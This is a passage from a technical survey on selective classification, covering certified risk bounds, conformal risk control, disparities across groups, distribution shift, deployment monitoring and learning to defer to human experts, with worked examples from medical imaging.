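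$\delta$ limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate, not the chance that a given certificate is false. If a classifier is so poor that every threshold is unsafe, every certificate it gets is false, although it gets one at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time. Trying several target error rates and keeping the most attractive result creates more chances of failure. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not correct for the six or seven targets they tried on each task because $\delta$ was so small, but they noted that a correction would be easy to add.

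The calibration examples must also be independent. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied the guaranteed-risk procedure to a system that identifies molecules from their mass spectra by ranking up to 256 candidates. Their test set had 17,556 spectra but only 2,998 molecules. Spectra of the same molecule probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the calibration half contains less information than the binomial formula assumes. The measured risk was still below the target in every setting they tried.

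### Low risk with almost no answers

A limit on risk doesn't ensure that a system is useful. Jürgens and colleagues could accept up to 87% of the spectra at a target risk of 50% when a success meant having the right molecule among the top 20 candidates. But the system failed on 52% of spectra without rejection, so the target was only two percentage points lower. When only an exact match counted, the system was right on 13% of spectra, and the procedure could accept only a small subset of the spectra.

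A classifier that never answers has a generalised risk of zero. The binomial bound on selective risk is slightly harder to satisfy by abstaining, because it requires a minimum number of accepted examples, but that minimum doesn't grow with the calibration set. For a 1% target and $\delta = 0.001$, a fixed threshold that accepts 688 of a million calibration cases meets the target if all 688 are classified correctly, even though coverage is under 0.1%.

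In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) describes building a system that labels security alerts with the type of attack and leaves doubtful ones to an analyst. In one training run, a classifier met its risk target without labelling any alerts. This did not happen again when Li retrained the classifier, but the risk target still allowed it.

### Conformal risk control

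Li's system uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. Li scores each label as 1 minus its estimated probability. The user sorts the scores of the true labels in a calibration set from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the cut-off, which is the 191st for 200 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$. For a new alert, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. Conformal risk control extends the method to losses other than leaving the true label out of the set.

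The machine answers only if the set contains exactly one label. If that answer is wrong, the set must have left out the true label, so

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le P(\text{true label not in the set}) \le \alpha.$$

This limits the generalised risk but barely constrains the selective risk when coverage is low. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and the machine accepts 5% of cases, all of its answers could be wrong.

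The rule also differs from an ordinary confidence threshold. Let $\tau$ be 1 minus the cut-off. The set contains one label exactly when $\tau$ is above the second-highest probability and at or below the highest. The machine would answer the smudged digit, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, at $\tau = 0.5$ but not at 0.2 or 0.8. A larger $\alpha$ raises $\tau$ and can leave some sets empty, so tolerating more errors may reduce coverage.

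To rule out a machine that hardly ever answers, Li adds a minimum coverage $\rho$. Selective risk is generalised risk divided by coverage, so the two limits together give

$$R \le \frac{\alpha}{\rho}, \qquad P(\text{accepted and right}) \ge \rho - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.8$, at most 6.25% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the machine answers at least 75% of all cases correctly.

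Checking the coverage requires only unlabelled cases, as with SelectiveNet. With 1,000 of them and $\delta = 0.05$, the user subtracts 3.9 percentage points from the measured coverage to get a lower limit on the true coverage.

Li acknowledges that these two limits do not combine into a single guarantee. The coverage limit holds with probability $1 - \delta$ for the threshold in use, while the conformal limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 200 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance that a prediction set omits the true label is above 5% for about 45% of calibration sets. Some of these omissions occur on deferred cases, where they cause no wrong answer, but there is no stated probability that the 6.25% limit holds for a given system.

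Li tested six open language models on three sets of network alerts at four values of $\alpha$, with five random splits each. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the measured generalised risk was at or below $\alpha$ on all five splits. The other seven exceeded $\alpha$ on at least one split, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds on average. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the systems labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly on average, though each data set had only two or three types of attack to choose from.

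### Joint certificates for risk and coverage

For a single threshold chosen on other data, two binomial bounds are enough to bound selective risk and coverage jointly. For example, if the threshold accepts 600 of 1,000 new labelled cases and 42 of those 600 are errors, then with half of $\delta = 0.05$ assigned to each bound, selective risk is at most 9.4% and coverage is at least 56.8%. Both bounds hold with probability at least 95%.

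Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, extend this to a choice among many settings and to losses other than 0-1 loss. In their version, one threshold decides whether to answer and another controls what the answer is, such as how many labels it may include. The user lists $m$ pairs of thresholds and sets a target risk $r^*$ and a minimum coverage $\pi_{\min}$. For each pair, the method computes

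$$Z = g(X)\,\big(\ell - r^*\big), \qquad E[Z] = \phi\,(R - r^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the answer. Deferred cases contribute zero. The selective risk is below the target exactly when the average of $Z$ is negative, so there is no need to estimate a ratio.

A pair passes if an upper bound on the average of $Z$ is at most zero and a lower bound on coverage is at least $\pi_{\min}$. The bounds hold for all $m$ pairs at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$, so the user may pick any pair that passes. The method chooses the one with the highest guaranteed utility, which counts the value of the answers minus a penalty for each abstention. If no pair passes, it marks the request as infeasible.

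The guarantee requires independent cases from one population, a bounded loss, and separate data for training, for choosing the list of thresholds, and for the certificate itself. The certificate data must also contain at least

$$\frac{32\ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}$$

cases. For 35 pairs, $\delta = 0.05$ and a minimum coverage of 1%, that is about 32,000.

The bound on $Z$ uses the variance observed in the data. When the machine accepts few cases, most values of $Z$ are zero and the variance is small. A simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of possible losses. As the minimum coverage $\pi_{\min}$ falls, the safety margin Yu and Liu need grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$, while the simpler bound's grows in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$. At a minimum coverage of 1%, these factors are 10 and 100.

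In the ImageNet tests with a target risk of 5%, the highest certified coverage was 27.5% for ResNet-50, 80.5% for ResNet-101 and 82.9% for ResNet-152. The standard Hoeffding bound certified no pairs. A better version, which uses the measured coverage instead of the minimum, reached the same maximum coverage for each network but certified fewer pairs (7 instead of 21 for ResNet-50). The classifiers in these tests could give several labels at once, so their coverages are not comparable with those of a classifier that must name one class.

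The method had a clearer advantage on COCO, a set of photographs. Here a network labels every pixel, and the loss is the share of pixels it gets wrong. With a target risk of 10%, the method certified a median coverage of 22.1%, while the Hoeffding bound again certified nothing. One of the 30 random splits was infeasible, and none of the other 29 had a test risk above the target.

On ADE20K, another set of labelled scenes, the Hoeffding bound certified 4.3 percentage points more coverage with one network and 10.7 with another. Yu and Liu's guarantee did not apply there, because its condition required about 2,700 images for the certificate and they had only 1,500.

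## For which groups and conditions does an average guarantee fail?

Consider a classifier that reads chest X-rays for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so most of the training patients with fluid also had a tube, and the classifier has partly learned to look for the tube. It does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube yet. These are invented results for 1,000 patients, before and after the hospital sets a threshold:

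| Patients | Number | Wrong at full coverage | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no tube | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 54 (6%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 114 (11.4%) | 750 | 49 (6.5%) |

The threshold lowers the overall selective risk from 11.4% to 6.5%, but raises the risk for untreated patients from 60% to 70%. In that group, the classifier is more confident when it is wrong, so the threshold removes 25 of the 40 right answers but only 25 of the 60 wrong ones.

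The hospital could still get a certificate. If these were calibration cases and it had fixed the threshold in advance, the binomial bound at $\delta = 0.05$ would be about 8%, below a 10% target. The certificate would be valid, but a patient with untreated fluid could learn almost nothing from it.

These patients have fewer unflagged errors than before, 35 instead of 60, so abstention has not harmed them directly, provided somebody reads the other 50 scans properly. But doctors may mistake acceptance for a sign that an answer is reliable.

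### Accuracy by group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets in which some feature usually accompanies a label without being good evidence for it, and formed a group for each combination of label and feature. Blond men in CelebA, for example, make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

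| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion in X-rays | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

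Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group, compared with more than three quarters in the next-worst.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but draws them at random from all groups. In the X-ray example, the imaginary classifier would reduce the untreated patients' selective risk from 60% to 45%, whereas the real threshold raises it to 70%. Softmax response did substantially worse than the imaginary classifier for the worst groups, and Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

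Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which networks were already known to rely on misleading features. They also selected the CheXpert-device training images so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of them. The experiments are good evidence that abstention can widen a gap between groups, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Confident errors and the margin

To explain the curves, Jones and colleagues use the *margin* $M$ of each case. This is the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong, on a scale where zero means the network has no preference between the classes. A threshold $\tau$ removes the cases with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

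$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84% of this group at full coverage, and on 96% of the accepted cases at $\tau = 1$. If another group has the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.25, the same change in threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Most of this group's margins are below zero, so a strict threshold leaves mostly confident errors.

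Jones and colleagues prove that, when a group's margin distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as normal distributions do, a stricter threshold never lowers the group's accuracy on accepted examples if its full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never raises it otherwise. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group is below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst groups are above 50% but have lopsided distributions with a long tail of confident errors.

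Based on this analysis, Jones and colleagues tried to make the groups more equal before adding a threshold. They trained networks with *group DRO*, which minimises the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy at full coverage became much more similar across groups, and the worst group now improved as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the random reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

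Equal accuracy alone would not guarantee this, since two groups can have the same accuracy but different numbers of confident errors. Group DRO also happened to make the groups' margin distributions more alike. Its main drawback is that it needs a group label for every training example. Wrong labels can also distort the results. Accuracy still fell at very low coverage for two MultiNLI groups, but the researchers found that 17 of those groups' 20 most confident examples were mislabeled.

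### Who has to wait

The X-ray classifier defers half of the untreated patients but only 22% of everyone else. Untreated patients therefore wait for a decision more often, and are more often affected by the errors of whoever makes it. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities because uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. The rejection of rare classes in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark is a related problem. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which studied models of pupils' progress in mathematics at 80% coverage, abstention rates differed little between gender categories (19–22%) but rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes this rise to harder questions and doesn't consider it unfair. That explanation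 is reasonable, but the models still make predictions less often for older pupils.

When one group's cases are harder, equal risk and equal coverage conflict, and someone has to decide which inequality matters more. One clinic might see only bands A and B of the five-band example, and another only D and E. If each clinic must keep selective risk below 10%, the first can accept every case and the second none. If each must accept half its cases, their error rates on those cases are 1% and 30%.

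Some methods make fairness part of the decision to abstain. In an experiment on predicting incomes, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that with ordinary uncertainty-based abstention, false negative rates differed between groups by up to 0.4, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair halved the largest gap to 0.2, but improved overall performance slightly less than ordinary abstention did. Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that some criteria, such as equal error rates across groups, can be impossible to satisfy if a classifier must decide every case.

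Unequal abstention can also be deliberate. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

### Separate thresholds and calibration

Certifying a separate threshold for each group can remedy this, but only if a new case's group is known before the case is classified. The hospital can see whether a patient has a chest tube, but it can't set a threshold for patients with fluid and no tube, because it relies on the classifier to detect the fluid.

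Each group also needs its own labelled cases. With a 10% target and $\delta = 0.05$, a fixed threshold needs at least 29 accepted cases without an error. If five groups must meet the target simultaneously and share $\delta$ equally, each needs at least 44. For a 1% target, the figures are 299 and 459.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how much coverage falls on school science questions when each group has its own threshold. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds and aimed for an error rate of at most 10% in each. With one threshold for all questions, the language model Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of them with an error rate of 7.0%. With separate thresholds, it answered 47.8% with an error rate of 1.8%. When the mix of groups changed, the single threshold exceeded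 the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so the hard third consisted of its least confident answers. Certifying each third separately stops easy questions from compensating for hard ones, which removes many answers. This loss is probably not a good estimate of the loss from certifying groups such as men and women separately. They also repeated the test in which the mix of easy and hard questions changes, using another model to define difficulty, and the single threshold still failed.

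Setting a separate threshold for each group sometimes increases coverage. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, and 49% of the fields were correct. Grouping the fields by how clearly each value could be matched to a place on the receipt increased certified coverage, because the group with the clearest matches could meet the 10% risk target even when all fields together could not. A single threshold was better on document sets with higher accuracy, and grouping gave no advantage on the same receipts with two other language models.

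Gurram's certificates show how much the assumption of independence matters. When he treated every field as independent, the certified thresholds accepted 17.1% of fields. Errors tend to cluster within a receipt, however, which roughly halved the effective sample size. Correcting for that reduced coverage to 14.0%, and a stricter method that treated each receipt as one observation reduced it to 6.0%. (The strictest method limits the average error rate per receipt, so it isn't quite the same guarantee.)

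Another remedy is to calibrate the scores separately within each group. With a common threshold $\tau$, each group's selective risk is then at most $1 - \tau$, because every accepted score corresponds to an accuracy of at least $\tau$. Raising the threshold can't increase the risk in any group, since it removes the answers least likely to be correct first. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict a number. If the features contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome, abstaining where the variance is highest reduces the error in every group.

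A classifier that is calibrated within each group can still have very different coverage across groups, and small groups provide little data for estimating calibration. A more demanding requirement is *multicalibration*, which Rabanser and Papernot describe as calibration across a large collection of possibly overlapping subgroups.

### When the population changes

A guarantee on selective risk applies to the population that supplied the calibration cases. If the share of untreated patients in the X-ray example grows from 10% to 20% and the classifier's accuracy on each group stays the same, the overall selective risk rises from 6.5% to 11.4%, above the 10% target.

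The inputs can also change. In Chow's example with two normal classes, the machine abstains between −0.693 and 0.693. Suppose a faulty sensor adds a constant to every reading:

| Added to each reading | Rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 47.4% |

With an offset of 3, the machine is almost always confident, but it is wrong nearly half the time. These errors are especially harmful because the machine accepts them and nobody reviews them. Unfamiliar inputs can also make a neural network confident and wrong. Its softmax layer divides probability only among the known classes, so one class can get nearly all of it even when the input belongs to none of them.

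No method can rule out every failure of an average guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary shift must either assume something about how the new data relate to the old or let the system abstain. It also describes methods that may reject the whole new population instead of individual cases.

Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers under two kinds of shift. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for cancer detection, and its test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. As the shift became more severe, the accuracy-coverage curves fell further below the perfect-ranking curve, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the classifiers became confidently wrong. But this gap, like excess AURC, depends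 on accuracy, so it doesn't by itself measure how much the ranking deteriorated.

### Thyroid scans from another source

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* used five networks trained on TN5000, a set of 5,000 images. The system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or their average probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed. The researchers chose thresholds on TN5000 so that at least 95% of the nodules recommended for biopsy would be malignant, then applied the policy unchanged to 614 images from another set, TN3K.

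| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Malignant among biopsy recommendations | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Accepted cases with the wrong recommendation | 4.7% | 36.6% |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |

In the last two rows, a wrong recommendation means a biopsy for a benign nodule or none for a malignant one, and the rates are calculated from the published counts. All 83 errors on TN3K were recommendations to biopsy benign nodules. The system made only six "no biopsy" suggestions, none of them for a malignant nodule.

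Part of the decline occurred because malignant nodules were less common in TN3K (38.4%) than in TN5000 (71.5%). If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules as it did in TN5000, this difference alone would have reduced the share of malignant nodules among biopsy recommendations from 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall to 62% must have other causes. The system recommended a biopsy for 22% of benign nodules in TN3K, about twice the rate in TN5000.

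Abstention therefore offset some of the shift, but not enough. The researchers' original policy for the external test was more cautious and sent 83.7% of images to a radiologist, but only 77% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. None of the five policies they tried reached 95%. The study covers only one external dataset, and the two sets also differed in how the researchers cropped the images, so we can't tell from it which difference mattered most.

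### What monitoring can detect

The rise in radiologist reviews from 31% to 63% would have been obvious within the first hundred images, without any diagnoses. The formulas in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) show that the system can count the cases it accepts in any recent window without true labels, but needs the labels to calculate the selective risk of those cases.

The abstention rate is an unreliable substitute for selective risk. When the faulty sensor added 1 to every reading, the abstention rate fell from 33.4% to 30.2%, while selective risk rose from 6.8% to 17.7%. A manager watching only the abstention rate might think the system had improved. If the meaning of the labels changes but the inputs don't, for example because doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the abstention rate won't change.

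More elaborate detectors compare new inputs with old ones, but *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) points out that traditional methods can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Some newer methods look for signs of rising error instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), for instance, tracks disagreement between models. Such signals can give useful warnings, but only if they still reflect the true errors after the shift.

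Monitoring the risk directly requires labels. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) allows the labels to arrive late, as a biopsy result might. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by combining a few true labels with many predicted ones. Its method guarantees a limit on false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the risk is still acceptable.

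In a system with deferral, most new labels come from the cases that people decide, which are poor evidence about the accepted ones. A hospital therefore needs to check a random sample of accepted cases as well. Suppose the selective risk was 5% and the hospital checks 200 accepted cases, raising an alarm if it finds 16 or more errors. The chance of a false alarm is about 4% if the risk is unchanged, and the chance of detecting a doubling of the risk is about 86%. A group that makes up a tenth of accepted cases would contribute only about 20 people to this sample, so the hospital would have to sample that group more heavily to notice a similar change.

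## Does a low error rate on accepted cases make the whole system accurate?

Suppose a hospital's classifier accepts 78% of scans, with a guarantee that at most 1% of those answers are wrong, and a radiologist reads the other 22%. A new patient doesn't know which of the two will decide, so the figure that matters to this patient is the system error, the share of all cases that end with a wrong answer. If $H$ is the radiologist's error rate on the deferred scans, the system error is

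$$S = \phi R + (1-\phi)H.$$

The first term is the generalised risk. The second is the share of all cases that the machine defers and the radiologist gets wrong. A guarantee on $R$ leaves $H$ free to take any value from 0 to 1, so it implies only that

$$S \le \phi R + (1-\phi).$$

Here the system error is at most 0.78 × 0.01 + 0.22, or about 22.8%. This limit unrealistically assumes that the radiologist misreads every rejected scan, because the guarantee doesn't cover the radiologist's errors. If $H$, the radiologist's error rate on those scans, is 5%, the system error is at most 1.9%, and if $H$ is 30%, it is at most 7.4%.

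Several guarantees cover the AI's answers but not the human's decisions. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) limits the error rate among the answers that an AI workflow releases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) certifies the answers that a language model keeps when it defers the rest to a human.

Other work assumes that the human is always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, to simplify the analysis. In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) limit the error rate of the combined human and AI decisions, even while the AI keeps learning from its reviewers. They also assume that the reviewers' labels are correct. Under this assumption, $H$ is zero and the system error equals the generalised risk.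 If such a system meets a 5% limit and defers 30% of its cases, but the reviewers misjudge a tenth of those, the system error could be 8%. The AI would also learn from the reviewers' mistakes.

### The five bands with three radiologists

At 60% coverage, the machine in the five-band example answers bands A, B and C, with 42 errors in 600 cases. It defers the 400 cases in bands D and E. The selective risk is 7% whoever reads the deferred cases, but the system error depends heavily on the reader:

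| Radiologist's accuracy in band D | In band E | Errors on deferred cases | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | 12.2% |
| 0.72 | 0.60 | 136 | 17.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 180 | 22.2% |

The machine has an error rate of 19.2% when it answers every case. If the weakest radiologist handles the rejected cases, the hospital would make fewer errors by letting the machine answer everything, even though the machine's 7% selective risk is much lower than 19.2%.

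The machine would get 150 of the 400 deferred cases wrong, or 37.5%. Deferral therefore reduces the system error if the radiologist gets fewer than 37.5% of them wrong, and increases it above that rate.

### Why average human accuracy misleads

A hospital may know its radiologists' error rate over all scans, but $H$ is their error rate on only the scans the model rejects. Those scans may also be harder for radiologists, so $H$ may be higher than their overall error rate.

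Suppose the radiologist in the middle row has accuracies of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.84 in bands A, B and C, and an average of 81.4% over all five bands. The radiologist in the top row has a lower average, with 80% accuracy in every band, but the hospital's system error is 12.2% with this radiologist, compared with 17.8% with the one in the middle row. Putting the middle-row radiologist's average error rate of 18.6% into the formula would give a system error of 11.6%, which is far too low.

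The system error at other coverages follows from the same figures:

| Coverage | Selective risk | System error, radiologist with 80% in every band | System error, radiologist with 81.4% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| 40% | 3% | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| 60% | 7% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 80% | 12.75% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| 100% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

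Reducing coverage from 60% to 20% cuts the selective risk from 7% to 1% but raises the system error with either radiologist, because both are less accurate than the machine in bands B and C. With the second radiologist, the system error is nearly the same at every coverage, because the radiologist and the machine tend to make errors on the same cases.

The effect is milder with real human labels. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty crowdworkers, and picked one worker's answer at random for each image. These answers were right 95.2% of the time. The best system accepted 51.7% of the images and classified 99.2% of those correctly, for an overall accuracy of 96.3%. By the formula, the workers were right on about 93.2% of the deferred images, two percentage points below their average.

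A simpler system in the same test compared separate estimates of the machine's and the worker's confidence. It accepted 79.5% of the images, and the workers were right on only about 91% of the rest. Overall accuracy was 95.1%, no better than the workers alone.

A combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier and a simulated moderator looked for offensive tweets. The gap in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets was 0.226 with the classifier alone, 0.03 with the moderator alone, and 0.449 when the system decided whether to defer to the moderator by comparing confidence.

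### Comparing the person with the machine

Chow's rule defers a case when the machine's chance of error is above a fixed cost $d$. If a fallible person takes over, the expected cost of deferring is that person's own chance of error on the case, plus any cost $c$ for their time. Write $a_M(x)$ for the machine's chance of being right on input $x$ and $a_H(x)$ for the person's. Replacing $d$ with $1 - a_H(x) + c$ gives the rule to defer when

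$$a_H(x) - a_M(x) > c.$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved this for $c = 0$, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any cost. As with Chow's rule, a wrong decision adds little to the expected loss when the case is close to the cut-off.

The rule can keep cases on which the machine is very unsure. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which a model detects poorly but a doctor detects even less well. The machine should then answer despite its doubts. It should also defer some cases on which it is confident, if the person is better still. Suppose a specialist reads the scans in the five-band example, at no cost:

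| Band | Machine's accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | machine |
| B | 0.95 | 0.99 | specialist |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | machine |
| D | 0.70 | 0.88 | specialist |
| E | 0.55 | 0.50 | machine |

Choosing the better reader in each band gives 148 errors, a system error of 14.8%. A confidence threshold that sends the specialist the same number of cases would defer bands D and E, for a system error of 16.6%. However, the first system has a much higher selective risk, 20.3% instead of 7%, because the machine keeps band E. A hospital that required a selective risk below 10% would have to reject the more accurate system.

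Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if ranking the cases by the machine's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the fallback. The two rankings match when the fallback is equally accurate on every case. They can differ if the fallback is a specialist, or if some labels are so noisy that nobody can predict them. When labels are that noisy, the machine is unsure and defers, but the fallback uses more resources and does no better.

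### A second model as the fallback

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested deferral from one language model to another. The first had 4 billion parameters, and Li had trained it to read reports of randomised trials and classify whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The fallback was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which had no special training for the task. On 1,218 test questions, the small model alone had an accuracy of 0.9269 and Gemma alone 0.8752. Their combined accuracy depended on how many questions went to Gemma and how Li chose them:

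| Deferred | Small model's least confident answers first | Random choice (expected) | Gemma's most confident answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9335 | 0.9218 | 0.9269 |
| 20% | 0.9171 | 0.9166 | 0.9261 |
| 30% | 0.8966 | 0.9114 | 0.9245 |
| 50% | 0.8768 | 0.9011 | 0.9261 |

When the usual confidence rule deferred 20% of the questions to Gemma, the small model made only 25 errors in 975 accepted answers. Its selective risk was 2.6%, compared with an error rate of 7.3% when it answered everything. But the error rate of the whole system rose from 7.3% to 8.3%. Gemma's average error rate was 12.5%, but the published figures imply that it got about 31% of the deferred questions wrong. The small model would have got about 26% of them wrong.

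At 30% and 50%, deferring the least confident answers was even worse than deferring at random. Gemma made 63 more errors than the small model over the whole test, and 61 of the extra errors came from the half of the questions on which the small model was less confident.

The gain at 10% is eight answers, and Li computed no interval for it, so it may be due to chance. Even a perfect choice of which questions to defer could have raised the accuracy only to 0.9573, because Gemma was right on 37 of the 89 questions the small model got wrong. A rule trained on validation data to choose between the two models did no better than the confidence rule. Li decided that the released model should defer nothing. Gemma also cost about eight times as much per question.

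### Learning to defer

The deferral rule needs $a_H(x)$, which nobody knows in advance. *Learning to defer* means training the machine on examples of the person's decisions, so that it learns when to hand over. In Madras and colleagues' version, the machine outputs a prediction and a probability $\pi$ of passing the case on. With $\ell_M$ and $\ell_H$ for the losses of the machine's and the person's predictions, the training loss for each case is

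$$(1-\pi)\,\ell_M + \pi\,\ell_H.$$

Ordinary training with a reject option would have a fixed penalty in place of $\ell_H$.

They tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using neural networks in place of human decision-makers. In one test, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's decisions for younger defendants or for male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the machine. The trained system then deferred fewer cases from the affected group and more from the other group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the machine or the decision-maker alone.

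The simulated decision-makers also had information that the machine lacked. When judging defendants, they knew whether each one had later committed a violent crime, which reveals the correct answer for those who had. The experiment shows that the method can find a group on which the fallback is reliable, but real judges don't have that information.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. The network's softmax layer has an extra output $p_\perp$ for deferring, and the loss on a case with true label $y$ and human answer $m$ is

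$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

The second term rewards the network for deferring, but only on cases where the person was right. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when

$$p_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{1 + a_H(x)}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{a_H(x)}{1 + a_H(x)}.$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the most probable class is. The smudged digit is a 1 with probability 0.70. If people read such digits correctly 80% of the time because they can see the rest of the page, the output for "1" is 0.70/1.8, or 0.39, and the output for deferring is 0.80/1.8, or 0.44, so the machine defers. If people were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44 for "1" and 0.375 for deferring, and the machine would answer.

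These outputs are good for deciding who should answer, but they do not directly estimate anyone's accuracy. One can recover $a_H(x)$ as $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, but in a real network this ratio may exceed 1. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) proposes an estimator whose values always stay between 0 and 1.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a limited classifier specialise in the cases that the person gets wrong. On 200 simulated problems with linear classifiers, Mozannar and Sontag's method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the two parts separately. This gain required a version of the loss that ignores the true label wherever the expert was right. With the standard loss, the two approaches did equally well. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) adds that this loss and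 several of its successors can miss an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when one exists among the functions they search.

The main practical difficulty is getting the data, because every training example needs an input, a true label and the person's answer. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 training images. They trained a model on these to predict when a person would be wrong, then used its predictions for the 50,000 images without human answers. At a human error rate of 4.8%, the 5,000 images contain only about 240 mistakes.

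In *PLACO*, Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that learning to defer needs many expert predictions, and they prefer to combine human and machine answers to the same case. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people instead of one, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns. Using many people's decisions would also help when staff change.

### When reviewers have limited time

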